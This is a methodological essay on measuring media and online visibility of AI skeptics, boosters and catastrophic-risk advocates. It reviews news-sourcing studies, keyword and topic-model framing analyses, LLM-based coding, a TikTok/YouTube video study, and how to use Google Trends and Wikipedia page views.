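Software can find names quickly but is less reliable at connecting them to statements. Lüders and colleagues used a name-recognition program for the first task, and it found 10,422 names in 851 of their 905 articles. They then discarded the names of companies and AI models, along with everyone whom no article quoted or paraphrased, and coded the remaining people by hand. This is slow, but it avoids treating everyone named in an article as a participant in the debate.

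Researchers need a rule in advance for quotations that a newspaper takes from a social media post or press release without speaking to the person. *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry* reports that J. Scott Brennen, who led the British study, advised newsrooms to avoid such "canned" quotes, including those lifted from other articles. If 40 reporters paste in the same sentence from a press release, it reaches the readers of 40 articles, but the speaker has made one statement and given no interviews. Marking each quotation as an interview, a public statement or a repeat lets the researcher report both how widely a statement appeared and how many statements and interviews the speaker gave.

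Counts of quotations can miss people who write opinion articles. In 2022 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell wrote a Washington Post article attacking corporate hype about "seemingly magical AI systems". The whole text was their argument, but a program that extracts quotations would find none from them, and if the archive stores authors' names separately from the text, it might miss their names too. Critics without a product to announce may reach newspapers this way more often than executives do, so leaving out authors is likely to undercount skeptics. It is safest to count authorship as a separate category.

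Name counts also miss people reporters don't name. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024), an audit of the New York Times, points to a sentence in which "civil society groups and academics" warned that competition with China could weaken regulation. A count of names would credit nobody with that warning. Barakat also noticed that other articles quoted people from the industry simply as AI experts and called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

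### Dividing by all AI articles

Besides share of voice, a study should report the share of all AI coverage in which each person appears, because even the most visible people are absent from most of it. Yoshua Bengio appeared in 344 of the 7,244 articles in a Canadian study, or just under 5 percent. Altman had the highest name count in *Dream machine* but appeared in only about 2 percent of the readable pages.

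To measure a camp's share of coverage, its mentions have to be divided by a total from the same outlets, dates and query. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) found 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI between January 2022 and July 2025, with peaks in January 2023, May 2023 and early 2024. Dividing one camp's mentions in American newspapers by that worldwide total would produce a tiny, meaningless percentage. Monthly totals are better than a single total because they distinguish a person who became more prominent from one whose mentions rose only because coverage of the subject did.

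How strictly a study defines an AI article also affects its results. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, included an article only if AI came up in the headline or opening paragraph, which left 208 articles from a year of coverage in three American newspapers. A looser rule would have added many articles that mention AI only in passing, enlarging the denominator and making every camp look rarer.

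### What the counts have found

In the British study, industry supplied 33 percent of the sources, academics about 17 percent, and government 5 or 6 percent. One article in eight mentioned Musk.

For *Entraîner l'actualité*, the Canadian researchers Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues ran name-recognition software over articles published from 2012 to 2021 in La Presse, Le Devoir, the Globe and Mail, the Toronto Star and Maclean's, and interviewed 14 journalists. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) summarized the results. Bengio was named nearly 500 times, more than anyone except a handful of politicians and technology leaders such as Musk and Zuckerberg. The most-cited critic was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions. No researcher who studies AI critically had more than 40.

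Bengio was mentioned about seven times as often as Hawking, partly because of their circumstances. Bengio lived and worked in Montreal, and he was more prominent in the French-language papers than in the English ones, where Hinton appeared more often. Hawking was a foreigner who died in March 2018, during the 2017–2020 peak in coverage. His best-known warning was that AI could end the human race, which makes him a risk advocate. A reader who took "critic" to mean "skeptic" would wrongly count his 71 mentions as coverage of skeptics, who held nearly the opposite view.

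Barakat audited a sample of New York Times articles about AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67 percent worked in the commercial technology industry. Of the people mentioned, 61 percent worked in that industry and 3.5 percent came from civil society organizations. Barakat's article doesn't include the number of people counted, so these percentages are best read as rough figures for one newspaper over three months.

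Two counts published in 2026 are more detailed but describe older news. Vicsek and colleagues looked at the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Lüders and colleagues covered ten German newspapers and magazines from November 2022 to April 2024.

| Study | News examined | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six UK outlets, eight months, published 2018 | Sources | Industry 33%, academia about 17%, government 5–6% |
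| Dandurand and colleagues | 7,244 articles in five Canadian titles, 2012–2021 | Mentions | Bengio nearly 500, Hawking 71 |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles in three US papers, 2021–2022 | Articles citing each group | Company people 75%, outside experts 64%, government 17%, activists 4% |
| Lüders and colleagues | 905 articles in ten German titles, 2022–2024 | People quoted | Scientists and entrepreneurs nearly level |
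| Barakat | New York Times, January–March 2024 | People quoted | Commercial technology 67% |

The figures in the last column cover different countries and outlets and use different units, so they don't show that industry's share doubled between 2018 and 2024. Vicsek and colleagues found company people in 155 articles, or 75 percent of the total, but most articles cited more than one kind of source. If each kind of source counts once for every article it appears in, company people make up only 43 percent of the 364 appearances.

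The way a study groups its experts affects its results just as much. Lüders and colleagues cite an earlier American study, by Chuan and others in 2019, in which 65 percent of 399 articles used business sources, 29 percent used researchers, and 24 percent used experts from outside science, such as scholars of ethics. Industry appears heavily dominant when compared with researchers alone, but less so when the two expert groups are combined. Their total is 53 percent, although this counts articles that used both groups twice.

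The German result is the clearest exception to the pattern. It may show that German reporters sought a wider range of sources, or that they had fewer AI executives nearby to call. The sample also consisted of general newspapers and magazines, with no business daily. The nearest equivalent for 2025 is CARMA's breakdown of commentators, in which chief executives were well ahead of academics. Industry is the largest group of sources in most of these counts, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the sample and the counting method.

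### An employer is not a camp

These studies recorded where people worked or, in Canada, how often particular names appeared. None sorted people into skeptics, boosters and risk advocates. Marcus would count as an academic in most of the studies, and so would Hinton after he left Google. Yudkowsky, who works for a nonprofit, would be grouped with digital rights campaigners under civil society. Amodei would be part of Barakat's 67 percent even when warning of catastrophe. The other 33 percent includes government officials and professors who are enthusiastic about AI, so it is almost no guide to how many skeptics the New York Times quoted.

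One example that Lüders and colleagues used to explain their coding shows why sources are difficult to classify. In January 2023 the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel quoted a tweet in which Altman, the head of the company that built ChatGPT, called the product "incredibly limited" and warned that it gave a misleading impression of greatness. Classified by employer, Altman is an industry source, even though he was making a capability skeptic's argument.

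University posts can mislead in the other direction, since leading Canadian AI scientists often divided their time between publicly funded laboratories and large technology companies, as Dandurand and colleagues stress. Vicsek and colleagues dealt with this by asking whether each source had a stake in the particular system under discussion, as a professor does when describing her own invention. This is a better test of independence than the source's employer, but it doesn't show whether the source is a skeptic, a promoter or a catastrophic-risk advocate.

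People also change their positions after a count ends. The Canadian researchers described Bengio as an advocate of developing and deploying AI, which puts him closest to the boosters for 2012–2021. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The following month, according to a writer for the Canadian news site The Logic who was in the audience, he said that chatbots could become "as destructive as nuclear bombs" within as little as two years. Hinton changed his position at about the same time. Anyone who applied today's labels to the old articles would conclude that Canadian newspapers cited risk advocates more than any other scientists in the 2010s, even though readers then were mostly hearing the two men promote the field.

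### Is heavy industry sourcing a bias?

Nielsen reports that technologists complain in private of relentlessly negative stories about killer robots, and that the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented an "AI panic" in parts of the media. Nielsen himself reads the research as showing that industry leads the coverage and that reporters often take its claims at face value. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarizes a study of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil that found more critical reporting than scholars had assumed.

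The best defense of reporters is that companies make most of the AI news. Nearly 60 percent of the British articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives. JRC lists technological and corporate developments among the main topics of mainstream coverage. A journalist writing about a new model has to speak to the company that made it. On this view, executives are prominent because the news is about what their companies do, and a count of their names measures corporate activity.

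Barakat's two percentages allow a rough test of that explanation. If industry people appeared mainly as subjects, they should make up a larger share of the people mentioned than of the people quoted. Their share was smaller, at 61 percent of those mentioned and 67 percent of those quoted. Assuming that everyone quoted also counted as mentioned, a person from the technology industry who appeared in an article was about 30 percent more likely to be quoted than other people who appeared. The test isn't decisive, because the subject of a story is often also the person a reporter most needs to quote.

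Critics reply that journalists choose what counts as a story. In the French-language part of the Canadian sample, nearly 45 percent of AI coverage ran in the business pages, where a funding round is news but harm to workers or tenants may not be. Journalists also turn to AI developers partly out of habit. One Canadian journalist asked who could be better placed to talk about AI than the person making it. Developers can explain how a system works, but they are a poor source on whether it works as well as they say.

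Vicsek and colleagues found 167 articles that cited someone with a stake in the AI product under discussion. Of these, 115 also cited other people. The remaining 52, or 31 percent, did not, and they were more favorable to AI than the rest. In Germany, Lüders and colleagues found that scientists appeared about as often as entrepreneurs, but the people quoted were much more likely to have practical experience of building AI than research knowledge of how the systems function.

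The evidence that industry influences which stories get written is therefore stronger than the evidence that journalists generally refuse to quote outsiders. The difference matters especially for capability skeptics, because an editor can quote plenty of academics on regulation, jobs and ethics without quoting anyone who has tested whether a new model does what its maker promises.

A count can help separate the effect of events from that of reporters' habits by recording the occasion for each article, such as a launch, a court case or a piece of research, and comparing sources within each type. If executives dominate coverage of launches but not of regulation, their prominence mostly reflects which events are covered. If they dominate every type, reporters' habits are the more likely cause. Comparing people in the same role can also help. The Reuters Institute's list of 150 academics is suited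 to this because some hold industry posts and others don't. If those with industry posts were mentioned more often than equally cited scholars without them, that would suggest that company ties bring coverage, though companies may also hire professors whom journalists already like to call.

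## Measuring how visible each camp's arguments are

A count of names misses arguments that spread without them. A reporter can write that investors fear an AI bubble without mentioning Zitron, and a teenager on TikTok can say that AI will kill everyone without having heard of Yudkowsky. Vicsek and colleagues found 52 articles whose only sources had a stake in the product, but 11 of them still presented AI's drawbacks as outweighing its benefits because the journalists had added their own criticism. Anyone counting sources would credit all 52 to the people building or selling the product.

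To count arguments, researchers have to identify the claims in each text, but they often measure something easier to detect instead. An article's topic is what it covers, such as data centers. Its frame is the angle from which it presents AI, such as a race, a threat or an economic opportunity. Its tone is how positive or negative it sounds, and its stance is whether it supports or disputes a particular claim. The camps differ in stance, which a tone score can't measure.

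### Keyword searches

Researchers can find an argument by searching for the words that usually go with it. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched 7.9 million articles published from 2012 to 2020 by 325 sources in the United States, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. It assigned an article the "Competition" frame if a term such as "arms race", "battle" or "rivalry" appeared within 20 characters of a reference to AI, and used separate lists of terms for three other frames, "Killer Robots", "World Without Work" and "Economic Gold Rush". Only 3,207 of the AI articles, or 2.6 percent, had any of the four frames.

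Competition was well ahead of the others. But 43 percent of the AI articles came from PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute companies' announcements. Subtracting those three services changes the order:

| Frame | Uses, all sources | Uses without the three services |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 1,193 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 610 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 369 |
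| Killer Robots | 480 | 444 |

The Killer Robots frame moves from last place to third. PR Newswire had 208 uses of the Gold Rush frame and 27 of Killer Robots, while the New York Times had 7 and 121. A study should exclude press releases if it covers only what journalists wrote and include them if it covers everything companies and journalists published, although few members of the public read PR Newswire.

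The four frames also fit the camps badly. Imbrie and colleagues included "existential risk" among the search terms for Killer Robots, a frame otherwise about autonomous weapons, so its count combined warnings of human extinction with disputes about the laws of war. No frame covered capability skeptics' arguments. The researchers noticed articles about how brittle AI systems are and how they fail in unfamiliar situations, but they left this frame, which they named "House of Cards", for future research.

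Keyword searches pick up words used in another sense, which is why Imbrie and colleagues dropped "terminator" from their list. They also count rebuttals of an argument along with the argument itself. In the newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues read, "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and the articles that used them tended to criticize the ideas as unrealistic. A search for those terms would have counted such articles as visibility for the people whose ideas they criticized.

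The search can also miss articles that make the argument in words not on the list. To look for such misses, Imbrie and colleagues read a sample of 250 articles and found six, or 2.4 percent. At that rate, the roughly 122,000 articles without a detected frame would include about 2,900 misses, nearly as many articles as the search had found, so it may have missed almost half of the relevant articles. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true number of misses could plausibly be between about 1,100 and 6,300.

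The main finding still holds after this correction. Even if the real share was 5 percent, at least nine in ten articles mentioning AI had none of the four frames. Many advertised a product or mentioned AI only in passing. The study covers the years before ChatGPT, so its ranking shouldn't be used to describe current coverage.

### Topic models

A topic model groups words that tend to occur together, and the researcher then reads and names the groups. Because it needs no list of terms, it is good at finding subjects nobody thought to search for.

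The standard kind of topic model ignores word order, so "AI will replace doctors" and "doctors will replace AI" look identical. According to Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, the topics from such models usually stop making sense beyond 10 or 20. They analyzed 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts with a newer method that places words with similar uses close together in a mathematical space. It can usually produce 100 or 200 topics before they become incoherent. Because newspaper articles often cover several subjects, they used only the text within two sentences of an AI-related term, an average of 84 words per article. Using whole articles gave similar results, but fewer of the topics were specifically about AI.

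The main problem for comparing camps is that people on opposite sides of a question use the same vocabulary, and adding more topics doesn't solve it. A topic containing words such as "extinction", "Hinton" and "superintelligence" would include both articles that endorse the extinction warning and articles that mock it. Researchers also name the topics themselves, which is another source of error. Anthis and colleagues sorted their topics into broader categories by hand and interviewed AI professionals to interpret them.

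One debate that Anthis and colleagues identified is whether to slow AI development or speed it up. Most boosters and most catastrophic-risk advocates fall on opposite sides of it, but capability skeptics have no obvious place, since a person can think AI is overrated and not care much how fast it develops. Anthis and colleagues also mention an earlier scheme by Gilardi and others with four narratives: existential risk, accelerationism, immediate harms to society, and a balance of risks. That scheme doesn't include the claim that AI is overrated either.

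### Language models as coders

A researcher can instead describe the categories to a large language model and have it assign each text to one. Unlike keyword searches, language models can recognize paraphrase and negation. Their errors are typically harder to notice, because the wrong category often looks reasonable.

The study with the widest geographical range, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarize every harm or risk the articles reported and to sort the resulting 47,731 statements, which came from 16,312 articles, into categories. Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6 percent of those 16,312 articles, legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 percent,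 cognitive risks such as overreliance in 14.2 percent, and unsafe content in 8.3 percent. Existential risks came fifth of the six reported categories, at 7.2 percent, followed by environmental risks at 1.9 percent.

The 7.2 percent is a share of articles that reported some harm. It comes to about 1,180 articles, or 2.8 percent of all 42,853 AI articles. The researchers checked GPT-4o's accuracy against 1,060 statements they had coded by hand. It found 95 percent of the statements about existential risk, but a quarter of those it put in that category belonged elsewhere. Multiplying the article count by the precision (75 percent) and dividing by the recall (95 percent), as for name searches, reduces it to about 930 articles, or 2.2 percent of all AI articles. This is approximate because the researchers measured accuracy on statements, not whole articles.

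GPT-4o did this well despite what appears to be a mistake in its prompt. The published prompt defines existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, in nearly the same words it uses to define ethical impact. The model seems to have relied on the category's name rather than its definition. Readers could not detect this from the percentages alone, which is a good reason to publish prompts in full.

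Skeptics fared worse because of a rule that made sense for the study's own purpose. Allaham and colleagues reported only categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70 percent of the hand-coded examples. It found only about half of the examples in the categories covering hallucinations (facts invented by a chatbot) and poor performance, so they left those categories out of the results. In the hand-coded sample, 54 statements were about hallucinations and other bad information and 20 were about performance, compared with 38 about existential risk. Complaints that AI doesn't work properly were therefore about twice as common as warnings that it might destroy humanity, but only the warnings appear in the published ranking. Not every such complaint is a claim that AI is overrated, but an article on invented court cases is closer to Marcus's argument than to anyone else's.

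### When an accurate classifier gives a useless answer

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a six-country follow-up by the same researchers, shows that accurate classification isn't enough. Its categories come from a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT, one of which is AI system safety, failures and limitations. GPT-4o identified this category perfectly in a hand-coded sample of 300 statements.

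The category includes both "lack of capability" and "dangerous capabilities". Left-leaning American outlets' articles in it were about unreliable chatbots, while right-leaning outlets wrote about the possible annihilation of humankind. About 20 percent of the American articles on AI risks were in this category, but that figure can't show whether skeptics or risk advocates got more of the coverage. Both studies used a 2024 model, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but no model can separate the two arguments when the researcher instructs it to put them in the same category.

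It is better to base the categories on the camps' own claims. Separate yes-or-no questions for each camp work for texts as well as for people. A coder can ask whether a text contains the claim that AI is overrated, whether it contains the claim that AI's benefits justify rapid development, and whether it contains the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. For each claim, the coder should also record whether the text asserts it, attributes it to someone or disputes it. All three expose readers to the argument, but a study that doesn't separate them will count a critical review of a book as promotion of the book's thesis.

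Replacing names with neutral placeholders before giving the text to the model also helps. Hoxha and Qirici, who scored the tone toward each named person separately from the tone of the whole article, caution that language models may be biased for or against particular politicians. A model that has learned that Marcus is a skeptic may label an article skeptical even when he talks about something else in it.

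A model's labels need an especially careful check when the argument is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 articles warn of extinction and a model correctly finds 190 of them. If it also wrongly labels 2 percent of the other 9,800 as warnings, it adds 196 false cases, and more than half of its total is wrong. Checking 300 random articles would help little because only about six would contain the warning. The researcher should instead read a few hundred articles that the model labeled as containing it and a few hundred that it rejected, including plenty that mention words such as "extinction". This sample contains far more warnings than the full collection, so the researcher should weight each group by its share of the collection when estimating the error. Two people should read the articles independently, as when assigning people to camps.

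### Why some studies find hype and others caution

Studies of who gets quoted tend to describe AI news as led by industry, which readers can easily mistake for a finding that it is full of hype. Vicsek and colleagues found company people in three-quarters of the articles they studied from 2021 and 2022, but most articles contained neither hype (grandiose expectations) nor disappointment (complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises). Disappointment was considerably more common than hype. Hype was often confined to a sentence or two connected to someone developing the product, while disappointment sometimes ran through a whole article, including the headline.

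Other measures of the same articles give different impressions. Benefits dominated in 46 percent and costs in 37 percent, which looks mildly favorable to AI. Some 57 percent described AI as working well in some respect, and 53 percent mentioned its shortcomings. Existential threats came up in only a few articles and mass unemployment in five. Depending on the measure, one can accurately describe this coverage as dominated by industry, mildly positive or disappointed. The 53 percent figure is the best available sign that something close to the skeptics' argument was once common in the elite press. It is a generous measure, since an article can mention one system's shortcomings without arguing that the whole field is overrated.

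The choice of outlets also affects the result. In the Wall Street Journal, benefits dominated in 58 percent of articles and costs in 27 percent. The figures were 38 and 43 percent in the New York Times, and 29 and 50 percent in the Washington Post. The Journal supplied 100 of the 208 articles, so it had the most effect on the total. Weighting the newspapers equally almost eliminates the favorable tilt, with benefits at 42 percent and costs at 40 percent.

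Coverage of AI also differs by region. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) examined 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI, and the other 4,000, which came up in the same search but weren't mainly about AI, served as a comparison. The researchers used GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to state the moral of each story in a sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. Words such as "skepticism", "risk" and "greed" were more typical of North American stories, while "prosperity", "progress" and "cooperation" were more typical elsewhere. The morals of AI stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely to include a word from the researchers' "caution" list in North America than in the other regions.

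Piper and Pearman attribute most of this gap in caution to gloomier journalism in North America. They estimate that 33 percent of North American articles about AI and 41 percent of the comparison articles were negative. In the other regions, the figures were 13 to 15 percent and 15 to 25 percent. After they adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap fell from 15.1 points to 5.0.

The adjustment may not settle the matter, for two reasons. First, an article warning about AI is negative because it warns, so removing the effect of negativity also removes some of the caution that the researchers wanted to explain. Second, their published prompt for judging tone was about how the story represented AI. If they also used it for the comparison articles, those results may reflect passing remarks about AI rather than general gloominess in the news. The regional difference itself is better supported,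 because it remained when the researchers dropped each newspaper in turn and when they analyzed the two models separately.

The caution list is too broad for comparing the camps. It includes "risk", "safety", "privacy", "fairness" and "trust", so a story about extinction and one about a leaked database both qualify. It also omits "skepticism". The two models' most common keywords matched only weakly, scoring 0.32 out of 1 on a comparison of their top tens. Human raters still judged 96 percent of GPT-4o's keywords and 82 percent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. But a story can have many relevant morals, so those ratings couldn't show which model had picked the main one.

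Studies can also reach different answers because they measure different things. Allaham and colleagues catalogued harms, so their results can't show how often the news celebrated AI. The study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers summarized by the University of Manchester found that coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 mostly presented AI as inevitable but its course as uncertain, and compared AI to nuclear weapons and climate change. That portrayal is consistent with the views of both boosters and risk advocates, but hard to reconcile with the skeptics' view that powerful AI may not arrive soon.

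Of the three explanations, the choice of what to code probably matters most, because it changes the answer even within one set of articles. The effect of the period is harder to isolate. The studies from before and after ChatGPT used different outlets and methods, so they can't show how much coverage itself changed. *GenAI Governance Framing in Online News (GDELT 2.0, 2022–2026)* (Couaran, Pathania and Nair, 2026) covers 1.1 million articles, but it examines how the news frames the governance of generative AI, not whether it favors one of the three camps. Applying one set of questions to the same outlets for 2021, 2023 and 2026 would show the effect of time much more clearly than comparing published studies.

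### A test case from TikTok and YouTube

Studies of news coverage miss what people see while scrolling. In *Memes > Doom* (2026), the newsletter Free Systems analyzed about 25,000 videos from 2026 with more than 2 billion total views. The researchers transcribed the videos and used two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, to classify each one by topic and by whether it "adopted" or "resisted" AI. They calibrated the models against hand-checked samples. Adopting videos outnumbered resisting ones by about 3 to 1.

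At that ratio, resisting videos are a quarter of the total. Existential risk made up 8 percent of that quarter, or about 2 percent of everything:

| Category | Side | Share of its side | Rough share of both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI memes and effects | Adopting | 43% | 32% |
| Career and productivity | Adopting | 25% | 19% |
| Creative theft | Resisting | 22% | 6% |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | Resisting | 19% | 5% |
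| Job losses | Resisting | 13% | 3% |
| Existential risk | Resisting | 8% | 2% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | Adopting | 1% | 1% |

The last column may mix units. Free Systems weighted the topics by views, but it is unclear whether the 3 to 1 ratio refers to views or to videos. If it refers to videos, and resisting videos drew as many views in total as adopting ones, existential risk would have 4 percent of the views rather than 2. The existential risk figure could also depend on very few videos. Two percent of 2 billion views is 40 million, so one clip with 10 million views would account for a quarter of the total for that topic.

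Not all of the catastrophic-risk content is about extinction. The examples include a video on the danger of an Anthropic model getting into the wrong hands and another warning that AI can be "very demonic". Many of the most popular videos show Hinton or another well-known figure giving his opinion. On these platforms, warnings about catastrophe seem to depend more on famous names than complaints about stolen art do. Those complaints have their own hashtags and organized campaigns.

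The researchers collected videos that matched terms associated with positive or negative feelings about AI, so the 3 to 1 ratio describes the videos those terms matched. A longer list of positive terms, or positive terms that were more popular as hashtags, would have raised the ratio without any change in what was on TikTok or YouTube. Someone repeating the study could drop a random half of the terms on each side, recalculate the ratio, and do this many times. If the ratio stayed near 3 to 1, the choice of terms would be a smaller worry.

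**Many of the adopting videos make no argument.** An AI-generated video of dancing pandas is evidence that people use the technology, but it contains no argument that AI should develop faster. One reader objected that the analysis confused using AI to make a video with having a good opinion of AI. Without the memes and effects, the ratio falls to about 1.7 to 1 and existential risk's share rises to 3 percent. Also removing the videos that show off creative tools, another 15 percent of the adopting side, lowers the ratio to about 1.3 to 1. Free Systems says that these creators are mostly using AI, not making a case for it, so it would be wrong to report its result as boosters beating critics by 3 to 1. The argument that AI will transform science, a favorite of the companies, had an even smaller share than existential risk.

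**Views don't measure agreement.** Another reader pointed out that a video with 2 million views and a comment section full of complaints about "AI slop" counts the same as one that viewers loved. The platforms' recommendation systems also show people videos they never asked for. These are reasons not to use the figures as a substitute for opinion polls, though they don't undermine the figures as a measure of visibility.

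The analysis has no named category for the claim that AI is overhyped. A video explaining that chatbots make things up might fall under misinformation, and one saying that AI is too unreliable to replace workers might fall under job losses. A rant about useless AI features would fit "I hate AI", a general category that makes up 13 percent of the resisting side. A cheerful video of a chatbot failing at arithmetic could be classed as a meme and counted as adoption. The six named resisting categories add up to 81 percent, and some skeptical videos may be in the remaining 19 percent.

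If that whole remainder were skeptical, it would be about 5 percent of the collection, more than twice the share of existential risk. Even if none of it were, there could still be skeptical videos in the other categories. The study therefore doesn't show which of the two camps was more visible. Since the transcripts already exist, Free Systems could find out by having the models also check whether anyone in each video says that AI can do less than people think.

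## Comparing search interest and page views

Search records and encyclopedia traffic show what people look up, usually after they have come across a name somewhere else. They measure visibility indirectly, but unlike news archives and video platforms, which hold what people publish, they reflect attention from any source, including podcasts and conversations that no archive holds. The two usual sources are Google Trends, which gives relative figures, and Wikipedia page views, which are actual counts.

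### What a Google Trends score means

Google Trends is a free website that charts interest in a search over time. It doesn't reveal how many searches people made. Google explains that it takes a sample of searches, divides those for a given name by all searches in the same place and period, and rescales the results so that the highest point on the chart is 100:

score = 100 × share of searches in that week ÷ highest weekly share on the chart

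If a skeptic's name appears in 200 of every million American searches one week and 50 of every million the next, the scores are 100 and 25. Like share of voice, the score can fall while searches for the person rise, if total Google searches grow faster.

Google Trends plots everyone on a chart on the same scale, so adding Musk can flatten everyone else's line. Google removes repeated searches by the same person within a short time, which limits how much one person can affect the result. It also warns that Trends is not a scientific poll and that a spike doesn't show why people were searching. The figures cover only people who use Google, and *GoogleTrendArchive* (2026) notes that Yandex is more popular in Russia and Naver in South Korea.

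### Search terms, topics and groups

A "search term" matches the words typed. According to Google's *Compare Trends search terms*, a term of several words matches searches containing all of them in any order, unless the user adds quotation marks. Terms don't cover misspellings, so they can undercount searches for people whose names are often misspelled, such as Yudkowsky. A "topic" gathers searches about the same thing in any language, and according to Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends* it includes misspellings too. Topics also help separate people who share a name.

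Google Trends doesn't offer a topic for every person. If Altman has one and a little-known skeptic doesn't, comparing his topic with the skeptic's search term gives him an unfair advantage. The researcher should use search terms for both people, adding common misspellings with a plus sign.

For years Google Trends limited comparisons to five groups of up to 25 terms each. In August 2026 Google raised the limit to eight groups of up to 50, except on the older "classic" page, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Trends Lets You Compare 220% More Search Terms* (2026). A researcher can now group up to 50 names from each camp and compare the camps on one chart. A second chart without the most famous names is still necessary, because one of them could account for nearly all of a camp's searches.

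### Zeros and downloads that disagree

Google Trends can show a score of zero even when people searched for a name, because Google hides low numbers to protect privacy. It doesn't publish the threshold. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, found that the number of zeros in their data on flu-related searches rose by 40 percent at the start of 2024 and stayed high. They suspect a change in Google's software. A skeptic's score could therefore have dropped to zero that winter even if the skeptic lost no readers.

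Scores for the same name also change from one download to the next. Google keeps each result for up to a day and draws a new sample after midnight, Coordinated Universal Time. Sampling affects rare searches more. Chance typically moves the count by about 1 percent if a sample contains 10,000 searches for a famous promoter, but by about 20 percent if it contains 25 for a skeptic. Google also deliberately adds random noise, and cautions that a sudden spike for a rare search may be only noise.

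These differences can be large. *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* (2021) compared downloads for the same economics topic and found correlations as low as 0.496, where 1 would mean the lines rose and fell exactly together. Djorno and colleagues tested the practical effect by forecasting American flu hospitalizations. Their forecasts were worse with raw Trends data than with no search data. After they grouped related searches, smoothed the results and removed long-term trends, the Trends data improved national forecasts by 58 percent.

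The simplest way to reduce sampling error when comparing people is to average data downloaded on several different days. Four independent samples cut the error in half. Grouping names also helps, because a group can pass the privacy threshold even when its individual members can't.

### Comparing a famous person with an obscure one

Google Trends reports search interest in whole numbers from 0 to 100, so someone with 0.3 percent of Musk's searches scores zero when compared with him, even if their search volume clears the privacy threshold. Comparing both of them with a person of intermediate fame avoids this problem.

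Suppose A is famous, C is obscure and B is somewhere between them. On a chart of A and B, A's highest week scores 100 and B's scores 5. On a chart of B and C for the same country and period, B's highest week scores 100 and C's scores 20. Then:

C ÷ A = (5 ÷ 100) × (20 ÷ 100) = 0.01

At their highest points, C draws about 1 percent of A's searches. But a 5 could stand for anything from 4.5 to 5.5, and a 20 for anything from 19.5 to 20.5. Multiplying the two low values and then the two high ones gives a range of 0.88 to 1.13 percent. The width of the range depends on the people in between:

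| Route from A to C | Score at each step | Estimate | Range from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 1 | 1% | 0.50–1.50% |
| One person, much closer to C | 5, 20 | 1% | 0.88–1.13% |
| One person, halfway in ratio | 10, 10 | 1% | 0.90–1.10% |
| Four people, evenly spaced | 40 five times | 1.02% | 0.96–1.09% |

Errors multiply along the chain, but steps with high scores have such small rounding errors that a chain of five can be more accurate than a chain of two with lower scores. West (2020), in *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series*, calculated that each search in the chain should ideally have about 37 percent as much interest as the one above it.

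West turned this into a free program called G-TAB. It builds a list of searches, ordered from very popular to rare, and measures each against a single reference. To measure a new search, the program starts in the middle of the list and moves up or down until it finds a search of similar popularity. In West's test, which used "facebook" as the reference and a list made up mostly of foods, this took about two requests per search. On Google's own chart, the small Bavarian town of Arnstorf scored zero in every week of 2019 when Munich was included. G-TAB put Munich at about 2 percent of Facebook's level and Arnstorf at 0.003 percent, a ratio of nearly 700 to 1.

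G-TAB's error ranges account for rounding but not sampling, so a chain of comparisons still needs to be downloaded several times. Every comparison in the chain also needs to use the same country. *Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?* (2021) built a separate chain for each country it studied.

Google may eventually make it unnecessary to chain separate requests together. In July 2025, it announced a data service that uses the same scale for every request, so users can compare dozens of names (Google, 2025). The service covers about five years and still reports relative interest rather than the number of searches. Only selected testers have access so far.

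### Counting visits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia publishes the number of times people open each article. If one person's article has 300,000 views in a month and another's has 3,000, the ratio is 100 to 1, and researchers can calculate it without using a third person as a link between the two. They can also add up the views for everyone in a camp, which they can't do with scores from separate Google Trends charts. However, every page load counts as a view, so one reader can account for several. The public data for single articles begins in July 2015 and doesn't include where readers live or what led them to the page.

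A person without an article gets no views, however often people look for one. Sometimes the person's name redirects to another article, perhaps about a book or company. Wikimedia's *Page views* explains that such a visit counts toward the redirect rather than the article the reader ends up on, so a researcher can still recover it. For the same reason, views from alternative spellings of a name need to be added to the main total. If a person's article is new, the comparison should begin on the day it appeared.

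Automated traffic is a bigger problem. In a 2025 presentation, Wikimedia attributed 35 percent of its page views to bots and noted that they visit unpopular pages as well as popular ones. The public tool excludes the bots it recognizes, but any it misses can inflate the counts for obscure people by a larger percentage. Two hundred such visits a day would add 2 percent to an article with 10,000 real daily views and double the total for one with 200.

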